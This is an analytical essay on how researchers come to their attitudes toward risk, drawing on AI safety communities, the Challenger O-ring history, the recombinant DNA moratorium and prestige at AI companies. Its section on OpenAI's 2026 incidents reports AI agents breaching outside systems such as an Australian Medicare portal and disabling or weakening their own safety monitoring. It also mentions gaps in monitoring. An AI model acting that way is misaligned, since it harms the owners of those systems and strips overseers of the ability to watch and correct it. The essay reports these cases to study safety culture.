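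Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The circles formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly in moral decisions) and the study of threats to human survival. They looked at forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to an abstract from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work. This qualitative work is good evidence of what a newcomer will encounter, but it can't show how many newcomers changed their minds, or how many were already worried and went looking for people who shared their concerns.

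Fellowships are the most structured route. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs beginners to MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with a mentor for a first research project. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A programme with a cohort and a mentor is close to what organisational researchers call institutionalized socialization. But because MATS is so selective, a survey that found its fellows unusually worried about AI would be little evidence that the programme had made them so.

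Mentors influence both what beginners fear and what they work on. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, wrote in 2024 about the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They thought part of the appeal was practical: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Forums can also reward researchers with membership. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, which takes more than a job in the field. One way is to post good work on LessWrong, the forum's more open parent site.

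Transformer argues that all this has made the field insular. The same few funders support the training programmes and the research groups, and in Berkeley, San Francisco and London many of the people involved also live together or date one another. It warns that groupthink can pass for truth in such a setting. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in the same circle.) *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes the related criticism that the values of people worried about AI catastrophe are rooted in one subculture, and that long arguments built on several hypothetical steps will persuade only some people.

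People in the field have replied to such criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Supporters of this research also had little choice but to build their own institutions, because until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal.

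These replies explain why the community is closed, but they do little to show that its newcomers think independently. Some insiders evidently share this worry. For FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers what mistakes their community had made and told them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of what Ahmed and colleagues found, including the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders can challenge them, which would be an improvement if people did it. Insularity is a reason to check a group's conclusions, but it does not show that they are wrong.

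The only evidence from inside the companies is testimony. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that optimistic claims about AI faced a much lower bar than warnings. If these accounts are accurate, they describe socialization through rewards. A new researcher who sees that papers about a risk take months to clear could learn to treat that risk as unimportant without a manager telling her so. But these accounts may be unrepresentative, and other workplaces may differ. Jacob Coxon, for example, thought that attitudes at OpenAI and Anthropic were quite different.

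A person who goes from a safety fellowship to a frontier company may therefore be socialized twice, in different directions. Schein's mid-career managers lost most of what they had picked up at MIT within a year of going back to work. It is unknown whether safety fellows do the same, and the employer's prestige could make a difference. The fellowships know who their alumni are, so they could find out fairly easily.

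### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Newcomers may copy the standards around them, and those standards can slip even while everybody follows procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones led to no disaster. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

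Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They concluded that the ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. More flights came back with damaged rings, and each safe return made the next instance of damage easier to accept. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found soot where gas had blown past a ring. That April, a primary ring in another joint failed completely and the gas began to erode its backup. NASA formally restricted launches in response, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

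Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July 1985 that the problem could cost lives. The evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued on a conference call that NASA should not launch with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA managers disputed their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then returned to the call and approved the launch.

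In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan wrote that she had expected to find managers who broke the rules. She concluded that they had largely followed them, even when issuing waivers. The engineers had themselves signed off on damaged rings for years, which weakened their case the night before the launch, because they were asking NASA to be alarmed by damage they had repeatedly classed as acceptable. Their data also looked ambiguous because the people on the call compared only the flights with damage, one of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission later added the undamaged flights. All four launches with the joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

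The commission favoured a harsher reading. It found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly held much the same view. On this account, managers overrode a specific warning from the people who knew most because they wanted to launch, not because anyone had gradually come to believe that the launch was safe. They also reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring the engineers to show that the rocket would fail.

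Vaughan's reading works well for the years of reviews, when hardly anyone was demanding that flights stop. It works less well for the last evening, when several engineers plainly did not think the risk was normal. The override reading explains that evening better, but it can't explain why the same engineers had approved so many earlier launches.

If standards have drifted, a company needs outsiders who aren't used to the problem, and it needs to keep checking its practice against the original standard. If managers are overriding warnings, it needs to protect objectors or give them a veto. Drift is also harder for a junior researcher to notice. Someone who joined Thiokol in 1985 would have seen O-ring erosion recorded as a known and accepted condition, and would not have been there when any erosion was a surprise.

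### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

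The sequence of smaller failures followed by a large one resembles Challenger, but it is not enough to show normalization. Staff would have to have noticed the early cases, judged them tolerable, and let that judgement affect what they permitted next. When people found out therefore matters more than when the agents acted. If OpenAI discovered most of the May and June cases only when it searched its records after July, nobody could have grown used to them. The three-month delay over Medicare is equally consistent with late discovery and with OpenAI knowing but saying nothing.

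Showing that managers overrode warnings would require evidence that someone asked OpenAI to stop or change a test, and that a manager understood the warning and refused. None of these accounts describes such an exchange. METR's investigation of the break-in was unlikely to find one because its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

The evidence better supports a third explanation, that the rules or controls were missing or did not work. The isolation between agents failed in the July test, and METR separately reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps. Engineers at Thiokol could examine the rings after each flight and argue about what they saw, but a team cannot have that argument about behavior it does not monitor.

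Missing controls may be a sign of a company's culture. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents before it can monitor them properly has put speed ahead of safety, whether or not anyone stated that choice. But OpenAI's staff may have believed the isolation would hold. The number of cases doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company that searches harder will find more, and OpenAI decided which ones to publish.

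OpenAI could still drift into accepting such incidents as normal. On 20 October it described two further cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing the cases does not rule out normalization, since Thiokol and NASA also documented their O-ring damage carefully. If an agent does the same thing again and reviewers cite the October cases as a reason to carry on, they will be repeating the reasoning about the O-rings. To check for this, an outside investigator would need OpenAI's internal incident log, showing when staff discovered each case, who reviewed it, whether anyone objected, and whether the limits for the next test became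 looser or stricter.

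## Attitudes to containment: the case of recombinant DNA

In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), although it had not hurt anyone. They and their funders turned the restrictions into detailed rules, and had abandoned most of them by 1981. The people involved left letters, notebooks and interviews that make it possible to follow how individual attitudes changed.

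### Mertz, Pollack and Berg

Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's biochemistry laboratory at Stanford University in December 1970 as a new graduate student. Berg's group planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA that could copy itself inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz's job was to find out whether the bacteria would copy the virus's genes.

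She already had doubts, but they were about the genetic engineering of people rather than infection. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that she had taken a course at MIT in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed such engineering and who might suffer from it. She accepted the project partly for its value to cancer research. She recalled in 1977 that she had also thought it was "still a long way from being able to change people's genes".

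In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that escaped bacteria could spread cancer genes among people, and telephoned Berg to object. Mertz had not seriously considered the hazard he described, and his objection also revived her older unease about genetic engineering. She gave way before Berg did, telling him that she would not pursue the original project. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes her as saying that she did not want to have "created a monster that killed a million people".

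Berg took longer. He told Discover magazine that he had at first told the caller to go to hell. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he had some grounds for confidence, because many laboratory workers had handled SV40, and early polio vaccine had contained it, without apparent harm. But he then consulted other scientists, including virologists who worked on SV40 and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and in autumn 1971 he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. He did so because he could not be sure the experiment was safe, even though nobody had shown him that it was dangerous. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's managers expected their engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

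Mertz soon lost an opportunity because of the postponement. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a much easier way to join DNA. In her notes on her laboratory notebooks, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory holds, Mertz writes that she could probably have copied the hybrid DNA in bacteria that June, six months before the scientists who later patented the technique began their experiments. She sterilised it instead. In the notes she gives the laboratory's moratorium as the reason, whereas in her earlier recollections she said she had personally wanted nothing more to do with recombinant DNA. Both may be true, and neither means she had lost interest. In 1973 she wrote "Think of the possibilities" to a colleague when other researchers got bacteria to copy frog DNA.

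Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, had also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* in 1971, arguing that scientists should ask whether such experiments needed to be done at all. They never sent it because they feared retaliation from James Watson, the laboratory's director, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022).

### From one laboratory to a moratorium

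Berg's decision applied only to one kind of experiment in his own group. John Morrow, another of his graduate students, did the frog experiment with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Berg did not know about it until they had finished. After watching Mertz give up her project, Morrow chose frog DNA because he thought it much less likely to raise safety concerns.

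In June 1973 Boyer told a conference that he and Cohen had joined DNA carrying resistance to two antibiotics and grown it in bacteria. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes what followed. Donald Fredrickson is well informed but not neutral, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, and issued its rules in 1976. Two researchers from Cambridge, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, which took about half an hour the next morning. The participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the problem, and Singer and Söll published the request in *Science* that September. When the Academy asked Singer who might lead the committee, she suggested Berg.

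By then, *Time* reported, other scientists were asking for materials to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was shocked. His committee met for a day in April 1974, and in July it published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, or to DNA from other viruses. The 11 signatories, who included Cohen and Watson, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

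Everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium was voluntary, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, at least one scientist, the Alabama bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss, gave up work in progress. He promised to stop experiments of the first type and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

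### Asilomar and the levels of containment

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say on whom to invite. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said at the opening that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Signer, Mertz's old teacher, who wanted to discuss those subjects, but decided against it.

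The scientists argued for days even about safety. Those in each speciality suspected that outsiders would impose the harshest rules on their work. Watson wanted to end the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might treat a laboratory accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The next day, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement, including Watson, Cohen and Lederberg.

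One of the less eminent participants also seems to have changed the outcome. Most of the panel on animal viruses thought existing precautions for moderately risky viruses would be enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a minority report, signed only by him, asking that experiments with animal viruses wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the panel issued an amended report, signed by eight people, that endorsed a version of this idea.

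The conference's central principle was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels, each of which added to the precautions below it:

| Level | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
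| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Putting frog DNA into bacteria with the safest carrier available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened bacteria and carriers | Putting mammalian or tumour-virus DNA into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and carriers | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to an antibiotic |

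They judged that no existing facility was adequate for a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, and asked scientists to defer those.

Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, which Berg and colleagues thought more important, uses bacteria that survive only in laboratory conditions, and carries the new DNA on plasmids (small rings of DNA) or viruses that cannot spread to other hosts. If the two methods fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. For example, if one bacterium in a million escapes and one escaped bacterium in ten million survives, only one in ten trillion both escapes and survives. This calculation doesn't hold if someone uses the wrong strain by mistake. Berg and colleagues also insisted that researchers rigorously test weakened organisms before relying on them. A well-tested strain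 could justify less elaborate buildings.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. The full guidelines followed in June 1976 and were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Talbot (1983) explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that they gave every type of experiment both a physical and a biological containment level. At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies later adopted them, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that agencies could enforce them on scientists who received federal funds. But the guidelines were not law, so a private company could ignore them.

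### Why the rules loosened

In early 1977, when the NIH rules were less than a year old, Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher at UCSF, broke them by using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently without knowing the difference. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria before eventually destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to copy the insulin gene, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". That is one person's impression, but it suggests that newcomers were quicker to learn the importance of winning than of containment.

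Meanwhile the evidence of danger was getting weaker. At Asilomar two British scientists had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of K-12 turning into a harmful gut pathogen. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria seemed unable to process. A bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene would therefore probably not make a working product from it. Measuring the risk had been difficult because, as Fredrickson observes, the rules restricted some of the necessary experiments.

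Familiarity also mattered. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, saying that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". On its own this is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Even if each study had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, there would have been a 78% chance of no accidents in 250 studies. Inferring safety from a lack of accidents also feeds the normalization of deviance, but the biologists, unlike NASA, had independent reasons for confidence and had seen no warning signs comparable to the damaged O-rings.

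Competition made the restrictions more burdensome. Researchers who wanted to copy the natural human insulin gene needed a laboratory at P4, the highest level of physical containment. Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976, avoided this requirement by building a synthetic gene. There was a reason to treat synthetic genes differently, since the rules dealt mainly with unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA, and a synthetic gene contained none.

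Politicians gave scientists another reason to play down the danger. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium of its own in 1976. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. Berg, who had originally asked for caution, travelled the country arguing against such controls. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill, and by the end of 1978 the NIH had relaxed its rules, especially for work with *E. coli*. Singer said in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979) that the revision also included a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and a year later it made the guidelines voluntary.

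### Learning or self-protection

Many of the scientists concluded that they had been careful when they knew little about the risks and had relaxed as they learned more. The order of events supports this, since the Falmouth meeting and the discovery of introns came before the main relaxation. The relaxation also went furthest for the organism that biologists understood best. The Asilomar statement had already said that the standards should change as assessments of the risk changed.

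The other reading is that the profession was protecting its autonomy. It draws on the historian Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994). Yi cites the book in arguing that pressure for deregulation and private ownership helped loosen the rules. Yi also argues that scientists gained more control over the field's future by asking for NIH oversight. Even Fredrickson calls the belief in self-regulation the central theme of the controversy. In an oral history for Web of Stories, a scientist from Cold Spring Harbor recalled that before the moratorium "we wanted to seem like good guys".

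These readings mostly explain different things. New evidence explains well which rules the NIH relaxed, but not why the agenda at Asilomar was narrow or why Watson demanded an end to the moratorium before much had been learned. Scientists can be right that a danger is small and also have an interest in saying so, which is a good reason to let people without that interest check the evidence.

### What gave the objections force

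Pollack's objection passes the influence test fairly well. He asked Berg to stop a particular experiment, and Berg did. Pollack had no leverage except the opinion of other scientists. By Mertz's account, the restriction on her work lasted until 1978. Other partial explanations are that Mertz had her own objections and that David Jackson, the colleague who made the first hybrid DNA, left for Michigan in 1972. But the restraint was real, because Mertz had usable DNA that June and did not put it into bacteria.

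The moratorium is a stronger case because the scientists made a specific request and the NIH copied their statement into its interim rules. The threat of outside regulation may explain some of the agreement at Asilomar, but it does not easily explain the 1973 vote, which took place when the debate was still almost entirely among scientists.

Berg's standing helped a great deal. He could give up his own experiment, recruit eminent signatories and choose who came to Asilomar, while Pollack was afraid even to post a letter. But Ziff and Sedat, not Berg, started the process that led to the moratorium when they spoke to two sympathetic chairs, and Berg's reputation did not stop Morrow from working behind his back.

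Academic control probably mattered more. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, so the NIH could withhold funding. Commercial interests were already growing, however. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the call for a moratorium. Cohen later argued that the university could make companies follow the NIH rules as a condition of a licence. But the Stanford official in charge of the patent had conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

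It also helped that biologists could test parts of the hazard, for example by measuring how well a weakened strain survived. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in Distillations, sees a parallel with artificial intelligence, another powerful technology whose risks divide experts. The disagreements are more alike than the remedies, because biological containment relied on organisms that die outside the laboratory. Survival tests also could not have answered Mertz's original question of whether anyone should be developing genetic engineering at all.

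## How institutional prestige shapes attitudes to risk

Paul Berg's standing helped him persuade other biologists to stop their experiments, but an institution's prestige can also make its staff less cautious. Prestige could affect attitudes to risk in four ways. It attracts recruits, which changes who works there. It makes the institution's judgement about risk seem authoritative to them, and it makes belonging to the institution part of how they see themselves, both of which can change what they think. It also helps their objections reach more people, though this changes neither who works there nor what they think.

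The main studies of attraction, authority and identity looked at students, university departments and consulting firms. None of them studied an AI company.

### Attraction

For *Career Funneling* (2016), Binder, Davis and Bloom interviewed 56 people in 2013 and 2014 to find out why so many students at elite universities end up in the same few kinds of job. Twenty-nine were from Stanford and 27 from Harvard; 39 were students and 17 had graduated within the previous three years. Only two, both children of Wall Street parents, had known anything about finance when they arrived at university, and none had known anything about consulting. They knew technology firms mostly from using their products.

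Recruiters quickly changed that. Finance and consulting firms paid the universities for access to students, and technology firms paid a group run by Stanford's computer science department for a place at its careers fair. Each autumn, students watched their cleverest friends apply and feared missing out. They began to rank every employer by whether it recruited on campus. One Harvard student was sceptical of any firm that recruited at a state university. A Stanford graduate who cared about education dropped her plan to train as a teacher because she felt "You can't just be a teacher after graduating from Stanford".

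Many applicants had reservations about the work. Binder and colleagues cite a Harvard student newspaper's survey of the class of 2014, in which 31% of graduating students were going into finance or consulting, but only 6% wanted to be there in ten years. If AI companies attract people in the same way, some of their recruits will have joined despite doubts about the work, planning to do something else later. A company's ability to hire talented people is therefore weak evidence that they think it is safe.

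The interviews are good evidence of how students learn which jobs are prestigious, but they can't show how much prestige matters compared with pay and job security, which students also mentioned. Binder and colleagues found most of their interviewees through career clubs and referrals, and they had no comparison group from a less selective university. The best evidence against the idea that prestige attracts researchers would come from AI researchers with two offers, one from a famous company and one from an obscure company with the same pay, computing power and quality of colleagues. If about half of them chose the obscure company, that would suggest fame had little effect on their choice.

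Such pairs of offers are rare, because the famous companies have most of the computing power. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), uses a hand-picked list of notable AI models. Of the 95 released in 2025, companies made 87 without academic partners and universities made one. OpenAI made 19. Companies also trained the models that used the most computing power. Whatever researchers think of these organisations, few others would let them study the most capable systems from the inside.

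Even so, a smaller share of new researchers are going into industry than a few years ago. Stanford HAI tracks new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada. Among those who took jobs in industry, academia or government, the share going to industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The number going to industry hardly changed (280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024), while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. The figures don't show why. Companies may have become less attractive, universities may have created more posts, or companies may have wanted fewer beginners.

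### Authority

An idea from a prestigious institution might spread because people trust its source, or because the institution has more connections. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examined the role of connections, using data on 5,032 academics at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computer science. Just 18 of those departments had trained half of the academics.

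One study used the titles of about 200,000 papers to trace when departments took up five topics, such as quantum computing and deep learning. In 88 of 241 cases (37%), a department took up a topic by hiring someone who already worked on it, and in 81% of those cases the idea moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Most ideas that travel with people would move in that direction whatever anyone thought of them, because only 12% of computer science academics work at a university more prestigious than the one where they trained.

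Morgan and colleagues also shuffled the paper titles at random to see how often hiring would seem to bring in a topic by chance. Hiring brought in four of the topics more often than chance would predict. The exception was deep learning, the basis of modern AI, with an observed share of 35% against 34% expected by chance. Deep learning was so popular that existing staff may have taken it up on their own.

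The evidence that prestige itself gives an advantage comes from a simulation. A department that adopts an idea gets one chance to pass it along each of its hiring links. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, which represents the idea's quality. With $k$ links, the chance of passing the idea on at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a weak idea ($p = 0.1$), this chance is 96% for a department with 30 links and 19% for one with two. For a strong idea ($p = 0.5$), the chances are almost 100% and 75%. Connections therefore help weak ideas most, and the full simulation gave the same result.

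Researchers in this simulation trust famous departments no more than obscure ones, so the study is evidence that connections can spread ideas. Morgan and colleagues treat any extra trust in famous names as a separate, unmodelled effect. Former employees of a large AI company could similarly carry its view of risk into start-ups, universities and government, even if nobody deferred to the company. To test the effect of prestige directly, a study could present researchers with the same safety results under different company names. If they found the results equally convincing under every name, prestige would not be affecting their judgement.

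The nearest thing to a measure of authority in AI is how often researchers cite papers that companies wrote or funded. According to Stanford HAI, universities wrote 68% of the AI papers published in 2024 with known author affiliations, and industry wrote 11%. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most cited papers of 2022 and six of the 100 most cited of 2024, though those rankings change as citations accumulate. Companies may also be keeping more of their best work private. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

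Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used the acknowledgements to identify their funders. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and ten for papers with none. But the correlation between funding and citations was only 0.133, so funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. (The paper gives 13.3%, which is the unsquared correlation.) Companies may also fund researchers who would have been widely cited anyway, or produce software that other researchers must cite when they use it.

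The paper also describes industry-funded research as insular because it cites other industry-funded work more than average. However, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each had an even stronger tendency to cite work from their own group.

Citations are a poor guide to which dangers researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with papers from six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 as research on safety and reliability. By their count, about 15% of the companies' papers and about 12% of the universities' were about safety. So these companies did not neglect safety in their published research, at least by this broad definition.

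In their safety research, the companies mostly studied how to make models behave as intended and how to test them before release. Universities did nearly all the recent work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered what happens once people use the models for high-stakes purposes such as medicine and finance, or are exposed to AI-generated misinformation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities, so a student who learns the subject from its most cited papers will mostly learn the companies' version of it.

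Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish evidence that their products harm people. But the study's figures show only a correlation between employer and research topic, and part of it has an innocent explanation, since companies are often the only ones who can study a model before its release. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's dominance is already changing what safety researchers study, but it describes the pattern in almost the same words as Strauss and colleagues, so it is probably not independent evidence. None of these studies measured how worried researchers were, so they don't show whether a company that influences which risks researchers write about also changes which ones they fear.

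### Identity

Staff at a prestigious company may also come to think of themselves as the kind of people who work there. In *The best and the brightest*, Alvesson and Robertson (2006) studied how four consulting firms in Britain and Sweden encouraged their staff to see themselves as an elite. This self-image helped the firms attract and keep consultants. It also served as a form of control, because the consultants held themselves to high standards, often worked very long days with little supervision, and could be trusted to act in the firm's interest.

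Four firms are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Consultancies also have a special reason to cultivate an elite image, because clients can't easily judge advice before they buy it. Outsiders can test an AI model more easily, but how carefully a company behaves internally is as hard to judge as a consultancy's advice.

An elite identity could make researchers more or less careful, depending on what their group thinks excellent engineers do. Pride will make them reluctant to skimp on testing if the group considers thorough testing a mark of excellence, but if being first to release is what it admires, they will work long hours to get the model out. Pride may also lead people to take criticism of their employer's safety record personally. Alvesson and Robertson did not study attitudes to danger, so all of this is extrapolation.

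There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that working long hours among similarly paid colleagues harms a researcher's judgement about safety. Ellen's main example is a researcher who offered to read Ellen's outline of the problem of controlling AI but never did. Being busy would explain this at least as well as impaired judgement.

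If identifying with an employer affects how people judge its risks, their judgment should change after they leave, even if they learn nothing new. The fairest test would be to ask people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, because those who resigned in protest had already changed their minds.

### A reputation for safety

Prestige usually rests on talent or success, but an AI company can also be prestigious because people think it is careful. This could strengthen all four mechanisms among the people who worry most about AI. Nolan noted that Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with AI safety. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealists for work that makes AI more powerful. A representative of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, disagreed with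 Ellen's post and wrote that working at such a company could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. Another reader then asked whether the charity's recommendations lend AI companies some of its good reputation.

A reputation for safety also gives staff a moral reason to work fast. Nolan reported Jacob Coxon's description of it: Anthropic's staff believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. 80,000 Hours made a more general version of the case when it wrote that a "leading — but careful" AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

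1. Somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever this company does.
2. The company in the lead can do a lot to make it safe.
3. This company is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead.
4. It will remain more careful under the pressure of competition.
5. Its efforts to lead will not speed up the race so much that they cancel the benefit.

If all five are true, the company should try to lead. With several rich companies competing, somebody will plausibly build such systems. But the belief that somebody will is partly self-fulfilling, because each company treats its rivals' plans as fixed and so gives those rivals a reason not to change them.

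It is less clear how much a leading company can do for safety. It could use its head start to test models for longer, and it can study dangerous behaviour in systems nobody else has. Some executives also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. But Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting an AI far more capable than people to do what they intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. Without such a plan, being first is worth much less to a careful company.

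Employees can't easily check their company's claim to be more careful than its rivals, because they see only their own company from the inside. Ellen objects that staff at all three leading companies could use a similar argument to justify moving faster. At most one of the three can be the most careful, so staff at two or more would be wrong, and their sincerity doesn't help identify which.

Companies can also become less careful under competition. Ellen cites DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, which Ellen thinks made its research more commercial; OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft; and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. These examples show that the companies became more commercial, which is not quite the same as becoming less careful, though a company with investors to repay will find it harder to delay a launch.

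Whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining the AI race can depend on how much the extra competition rushes everybody. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that joining gives the careful company a 40% chance of leading. The overall risk then falls from 20% to 16%. But if the extra competition adds five percentage points to the risk in both cases, the overall risk is 21%, and the careful company has made things worse. Nobody knows the real numbers. 80,000 Hours guessed that slower progress would be better, other things being equal.

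The argument's most serious weakness is that it could justify almost any speed. The company has to be only slightly more careful than its worst plausible rival, rather than meet a fixed standard, so whenever the rival goes faster, the company may too. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. If they all reason this way, they can all speed up without any of them believing it has become reckless. A company could limit the problem by stating in advance what would make it stop even if a rival carried on, and by letting outsiders judge whether that point had come.

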